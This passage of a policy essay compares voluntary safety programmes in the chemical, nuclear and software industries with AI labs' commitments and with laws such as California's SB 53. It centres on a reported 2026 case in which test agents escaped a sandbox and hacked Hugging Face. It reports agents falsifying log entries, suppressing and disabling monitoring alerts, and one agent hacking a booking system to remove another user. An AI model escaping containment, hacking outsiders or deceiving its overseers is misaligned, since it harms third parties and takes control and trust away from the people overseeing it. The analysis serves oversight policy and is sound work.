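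If voluntary commitments work better when a failure would hurt the company that made them, AI labs' commitments should do more to prevent theft of model weights, which are valuable to the lab, than break-ins at other companies. The comparison isn't exact, since a stolen model could also harm many people outside the lab.

Economists could do these studies only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. AI labs face no equivalent requirement. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that trying a practice voluntarily shows whether it is workable before a government requires it, citing aviation as a precedent. This is a good argument for voluntary commitments, but a trial can show whether a practice is workable only if someone records the results.

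### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the US belongs to it. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and give the plant a rating. INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but not with the public.

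In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this worked because a serious accident at any plant would endanger the whole industry. The companies shared financial liability as well as a reputation. Under American law, if damage from an accident at one plant exceeds its own insurance, all reactor operators have to contribute to the compensation, and the bill can exceed $100 million per reactor. The industry's insurer also takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs money even if no accident follows.

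INPO also had a powerful regulator behind it. Inspectors had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board how poor its management was, and senior executives left. Peer pressure helped to change the leadership, but only after the government had closed the plant.

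The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly. INPO's president, James Ellis, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and now had none. Shutdowns are a useful measure because meltdowns are too rare to count. AI labs could use attempts to leave a sandbox as a similar measure.

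INPO's contribution to this is impossible to measure because every operator joined, which leaves no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, and the companies gained experience and had a strong commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing.

### A pledge from software makers

The closest match to AI labs' commitments is the Secure by Design pledge, which the US cyber security agency CISA launched in May 2024. Sixty-eight software makers signed at the start, including Google and Microsoft, and the number later passed 300. The pledge isn't legally binding. Signers agreed to work towards seven goals within a year, such as wider use of multi-factor login, fewer default passwords and fewer flaws of recurring types. They also agreed to show measurable progress or explain what had stopped them.

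The seven goals are far more specific than most of what AI labs have promised, and outsiders can check some of them by looking at the product. But no published study has shown that signatories' customers suffered fewer break-ins than other companies' customers.

The results of such a study would be hard to interpret. One goal of the pledge is for companies to publish fuller records of the flaws in their products, so a company that keeps its word may appear to have more flaws. Companies also join for different reasons. Ivanti signed in May 2024. Earlier that year, CISA had told federal agencies to disconnect Ivanti's remote-access products because hackers were exploiting them. In January 2025, hackers were exploiting another previously unknown flaw in its products. Ivanti might have done worse without the pledge, and its earlier trouble may have been why it signed, so the later attacks don't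 show that the pledge failed.

### How far the comparison carries

The table sets these programmes beside the AI labs' commitments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Programme | Outside checks | Penalty for falling short | Shared losses | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1988–2001 | Not required | No explicit sanctions | Reputation only | Air pollution 15.9% higher and accidents 69.3% lower than at similar plants |
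| INPO | Regular visits by teams from across the industry | Higher premiums and pressure from other chief executives, with a regulator able to close plants | Compensation fund required by law, as well as reputation | Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none, with no comparison group |
| Secure by Design | Not required, though outsiders can check some goals | Criticism | Little | No study |
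| AI labs' commitments | Varied and mostly on the lab's terms; six labs have promised to hire auditors | Mostly criticism | Reputation only | No study |

INPO combined audits, sanctions and shared liability, so it is impossible to tell from its record which of them mattered. The accident results for Responsible Care suggest that outside audits aren't always necessary when a company would suffer badly from its own failure. The pollution results suggest that a programme without audits or sanctions can be useless or even harmful when the harm from failures falls on other people. Break-ins at outside companies mostly resemble the pollution case.

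The Accord copies part of the nuclear model by calling for outside auditors and a board committee. But each lab chooses its own auditor, while nuclear operators all face the same inspectors. A team that inspected every lab could see good isolation at one and ask the next why its own was weaker. It could also use the same monitor at every lab to compare incident rates. If insurers then charged more for badly contained tests, labs would pay for weak security before anyone got hurt.

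Labs also have some of the shared interest that Rees described. After OpenAI's breach, politicians questioned the whole industry, and one contractor's mistake embarrassed four companies. The leading labs are also few enough that their chief executives could meet and hear each other's ratings, as the nuclear executives do.

The biggest difference between the nuclear industry and AI labs is competition. In the 1980s most American nuclear companies were local monopolies selling electricity at regulated prices, so an inspector from another company was no commercial threat, and companies didn't lose customers to rivals by spending time on safety. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's test systems could learn things worth a great deal of money. Labs would probably need inspectors who work for none of them, with access that no single lab could restrict.

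Reactors also change slowly, so inspectors could spend years learning how they fail. A lab may replace its most capable model within months, before anyone has seen enough runs to estimate its incident rate or judge whether a protection lowered it. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, researchers would need about 2 million runs to tell whether a protection had halved a model's break-ins.

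## Would binding rules work better?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had been in force since January 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they believe someone faces imminent death or injury (CalMatters, 2025). But a state official told lawmakers on 10 August that the law had not required OpenAI to report the breach.

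### Why OpenAI didn't have to report

The official was Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Snow said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. An analysis by the California State Assembly sets out the four kinds of event that count:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals model weights, and this leads to death or injury.
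- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

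Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only deception could have triggered a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI's own staff, and some agents did falsify log entries. But OpenAI could have argued that the falsified entries didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and the state evidently agreed.

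A later finding comes closer to meeting the definition. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the breach. That doesn't establish whether the company also voluntarily filed an SB 53 report. The public couldn't have read such a report, because these reports are exempt from public-records requests. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the state publishes only an anonymised yearly summary.

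Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill the gap, because they generally put the duty to report on the company that was hacked. A company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger SB 53.

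### Can a company hack by accident?

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the agents' actions would have been a crime if a person had knowingly done the same. On 3 August, the security specialist Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compared the breach to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread out of control across the internet in 1988. Its creator, Robert Morris, was convicted even though he had meant it as an experiment.

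Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a similar case against OpenAI is plausible. One part of the Act covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. The three lawyers think a prosecutor could call it reckless to disable a hacking model's safeguards while leaving the model a route to the internet.

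This argument seems weaker than they suggest, because recklessness applies only to the damage, and the law still requires intentional access. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, but not to do so much harm. Cohen and colleagues also cite a case against Porsche over a software update that caused unintended damage, but Porsche meant to send that update to the cars. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its agents to stay in the sandbox. To convict the company, a prosecutor would probably have to treat the agents' intentions as OpenAI's own, and no court had ruled on that question when Cohen and colleagues wrote.

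Hugging Face could sue for its losses under the same Act, but it would face the same problem over intent. The Act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, which is a natural way to describe what went wrong.

British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the UK's computer misuse law dates from 1990, and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do this kind of harm.

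A US bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold liable anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would also be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. After the 27 June alert, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had no reason to know.

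### Suing for carelessness

A victim can win a negligence claim without proving intent, but it has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed in that duty and thereby caused harm. OpenAI's own account contains much of the evidence of carelessness, including the decision to continue after the June alert. The harm may be harder to establish, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a company recovering from a break-in mostly loses staff time and money.

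In a law review article, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of using negligence law to govern AI model development, but describes this area of law mainly as a response to physical injury. A Lawfare article concludes that regulation would probably govern frontier AI better than lawsuits, though lawsuits could help until regulation arrives and support it afterwards.

Under strict liability, a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that courts would still have to decide who pays, since several companies may share responsibility. The article describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class.

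Porcaro suggests that an AI model's host and its user could be jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full loss from either. The same rule would be useful for labs and contractors, because a company attacked during one of Irregular's tests wouldn't have to prove whose misunderstanding left the connection open.

Liability changes a lab's incentives only if victims find out who attacked them. In the invented example from the discussion of competition, better isolation cost a company $30 million a year and saved it $16 million, while saving outsiders another $60 million. Liability would close the company's $14 million gap if outsiders could recover at least 23 percent or so of their losses. If most victims never learned who had attacked them, they might recover less than that, and the company would still have no financial reason to pay for the isolation.

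Liability would also have to apply to competitors. When better isolation delayed a new model by a month and a rival carried on, the delay cost the company $120 million. That is more than the $76 million the isolation would save the company, even if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. If liability made the rival wait too, the cost would fall to $40 million, and the isolation would be worth paying for.

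### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the breach. It was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under two older laws instead of SB 53. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. Neither depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

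The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company is working constructively with the state.

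California is asking a court to order OpenAI to test safely, make the company give up its profits from any misconduct, and penalize each defendant $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000. OpenAI probably spent more than that on computing power for its investigation. The court could count violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements to customers, but the order to test safely would probably matter more than the penalties.

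OpenAI told Bonta's office during the state's investigation that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the suit began, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The gap suggests that legal compulsion can bring out information that voluntary disclosure doesn't, although the incidents weren't necessarily successful attacks and Bonta says OpenAI gave investigators little else.

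### What the newer rules require

Legislators have proposed or passed rules that work in quite different ways. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Require yearly independent audits of large developers |
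| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Set standards for AI auditors, without requiring labs to hire one |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Require risk assessment, incident reports and adequate cyber security for the most capable models |
| Frontier Act | House bill | Require audits, license the evaluators and let the government suspend development |
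| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Require a means of shutdown and incident reports |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | House bill | Have a federal agency write standards for tracking and controlling agents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill | Extend liability for hacking to developers and operators of agents |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | No text published by 14 September | Make developers design against catastrophe and let the government block releases |
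| Anthropic's draft | In circulation; under revision | Allow unlicensed evaluators and let the government block a model through a court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders–Casar bill | Pause advanced development until a new federal agency sets rules |

Congress hasn't passed any of the federal bills, and those it doesn't pass by early January will expire with the current Congress.

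California's two AI auditing laws still let labs decline an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If a lab has one and someone later sues over harm from a model, the audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The independence rules are stricter than the labs' current arrangements. An auditor can't check its own past work or take a job where another business interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Anthropic's evaluator Accenture, which runs a joint business group with the company, might have trouble meeting these rules.

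Illinois went further and became the first state to require audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

The EU's law covers developers whose models are on the European market, wherever the company is based. It mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. It would therefore probably have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission could not fine companies under these rules until about three weeks after the attack.

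Much of the dispute in Washington is about who may stop a lab and on what grounds. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Senate draft would let the government block certain releases and let companies challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators were still arguing about how much power to give the government.

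Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court first. After Politico published it in October, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Like the Senate draft, it would override state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported.

### Would any of them have stopped the test?

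The most important decision here was the one on 27 June to let the test run, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A useful rule would have changed that decision or ensured that someone more senior heard about the alert.

#### Reporting

If SB 53 had covered escapes from a sandbox, its 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the second day of the attack. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. The shorter deadline could therefore have mattered a lot, but only if the law covered this kind of incident.

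To file a report, somebody would have had to collect the facts and sign a statement to the state. That could have brought the warnings from May and June together, although the report alone wouldn't have stopped the test.

A reporting rule would need a sensible trigger. The law professor Peter Salib said on a podcast that someone at OpenAI noticed the message board in May, deleted it and didn't raise an alarm. Salib suspects that staff see agents misbehave so often that one case no longer surprises them (Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), in *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*). If labs had to report every attempt by an agent to reach a system outside its permitted area, the state would receive thousands of reports, too many to read. Requiring reports only when an agent succeeded would produce far fewer, and would have covered the June case.

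Mandatory reporting would have made a clearer difference after the break-ins. Google could not have gone seven weeks without telling at least the government, and Australia's Medicare agency would have found out four weeks sooner under a duty to tell victims within 72 hours.

#### Audits

A yearly audit couldn't have changed the decision on the night, but it could have changed the rules staff were following. An auditor who asked for a list of tests without live monitoring would have found OpenAI's hacking evaluations on it. The auditor could also have asked who had authority to stop a run. An audit of policy documents alone would probably have missed both problems, and no audit would have revealed the package server's unknown flaws.

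#### Liability

Engineers on call probably don't think much about lawsuits, but their employer does and might have given them stricter instructions. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and what containment they are relying on. If OpenAI had followed this advice, a named person would have had to approve the decision to continue.

The Senate's duty of care would have had less effect, because a lab could meet it and still be careless with its hacking tests. The duty concerns catastrophic risks, and Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has described the work as about biological and nuclear threats.

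#### Licensing and the power to block a model

A government power that applies only to releases wouldn't have prevented the attack. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, at the government's request, according to Lawfare, but the model later took part in the attack during an internal test.

The Frontier Act would also cover development. But on 27 June nobody in government knew about the problem, and nobody at OpenAI thought a catastrophe was imminent. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill, which would pause all advanced development, could have prevented the test, but it would also have stopped much other work.

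A required kill switch wouldn't have helped in June either, since staff could have stopped the test and chose not to. It would have been more useful on 20 September, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed.

The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses more on finding agents than on deciding when to stop them. It seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Such standards might have helped Hugging Face or the Medicare agency spot the intruders sooner.

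The rule that best fits the June decision is much narrower than any of these. It would require a lab to stop a test if an agent gets out of its sandbox, and to get approval from someone outside the team running the test before restarting it. OpenAI has since adopted something close to this as its own policy, but none of the American bills, as their sponsors and the press describe them, would require it.

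### Do security laws work in other industries?

The best-known study concerns laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data has been stolen. American states adopted these laws at different times, starting with California in 2003, so researchers could compare states before and after adoption. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

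That is a modest but real benefit from a rule that requires only disclosure. The study may understate it, because people who receive a warning may also become more likely to report a theft. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Detecting the benefit took most of a decade of data from many states, so the effect of a law on a handful of labs is unlikely to be measurable quickly.

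The evidence for rules that require companies to buy protection is weaker. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson found that American healthcare organisations that invested in security before a failure had fewer failures later, but the benefit was smaller when an outside requirement had forced the investment. Part of the difference may be because organisations that invest voluntarily probably care more about security to begin with.

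*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a requirement can fail when organizations comply only for show. It covers more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Buying more security technology didn't reduce breaches by itself. The technology worked better in hospitals that had probably built it into their daily work than in those that had probably adopted it for show, judging by characteristics such as size and ownership.

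These studies are about patient records and stolen identities, so they can't predict how often an AI agent will escape. But they suggest that rules about what staff do work better than rules about what a company owns or has written down. A lab could buy an excellent monitoring system and still let the test continue.

### Objections

The hospital results support a common complaint about regulation, that companies produce paperwork instead of security. SB 53 also gives that complaint some support. Large developers have to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. OpenAI could have sent an adequate summary in June without mentioning the message board. A signed record that a particular sandbox was closed before a test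 is also paperwork, but someone has to check the sandbox to produce that record honestly.

Other critics worry that binding rules would hurt smaller companies. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that when the state passed SB 53, the lobbying group Chamber of Progress warned that it could discourage startups, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the law's approach could strengthen the largest companies. The law's $500 million revenue threshold addresses much of this concern. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly for the opposite reason, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security".

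The 2026 incidents give Newsom's objection some weight, since several happened in tests by Irregular, a contractor that would not be covered by a rule based on the size of a developer's models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's proposal to regulate dangerous tests instead would avoid this problem. It would require an open-weight developer that ran hacking tests to contain them like anyone else, which seems fair.

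Binding rules can also have gaps from the start or go out of date. SB 53 was seven months old when the first big incident fell outside its reporting duty. The gap came from the original law, which set the threshold at death, injury or catastrophe, rather than from new technology. The state's technology department has to recommend updates every year, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). In September, Newsom ordered a faster review, which was to advise by 16 November on reporting that covers loss of control, among other things.

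Giving a government access to a lab's systems creates a security problem. A state office that collects reports of escapes, unfixed flaws and weak defences becomes an attractive target for hackers, and civil-liberties groups worry about how the government might use the information. The exemption from public-records requests reduces the first danger, though it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the state acts on the reports. But a lab can report which control failed, when staff noticed and what they decided without including model weights or working attack methods. Victims and the public could receive a version without the sensitive details once the flaw has a fix.

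Companies that offer models in every state also object to following 50 sets of rules. Cruz has called such a patchwork "cataclysmic". SB 53 partly addresses this objection by letting California accept a report made under a federal standard instead of one made under state law. Accepting federal reports would be better than overriding state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement.

### When the law enforces a lab's own promise

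SB 53 combines voluntary and binding rules by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists the response to critical safety incidents among the subjects a framework must address, but each developer decides what to promise.

This has real advantages. Legislators don't have to design a sandbox, and a lab can improve its rules without waiting for a new law.

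But labs also have a reason to write weak rules. It's easy to tell when a lab has broken a promise to stop a test within 30 minutes of a serious alert, but probably not when it has broken a promise of "appropriate oversight". California's lawsuit creates a similar incentive, because its claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what the company said about its safety. A lab that had said less would be harder to sue on that ground. The nuisance claim doesn't have this drawback, because it concerns what OpenAI did.

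Enforcement has also been limited. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her auditing law could help, because it requires auditors to report whether a company followed its internal safety standards and to describe the limits of the audit. But a lab that expects a bad result can choose not to commission an audit, at least in California.

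Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, staff should pause a run if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule is specific enough to test this approach. If OpenAI put it in its framework, an investigator could check the logs to see whether staff followed it. But OpenAI could later remove the rule, as long as it published a justification. Lawmakers could prevent that by requiring every lab to have a stopping rule for dangerous tests, while letting each lab choose how to detect an escape.
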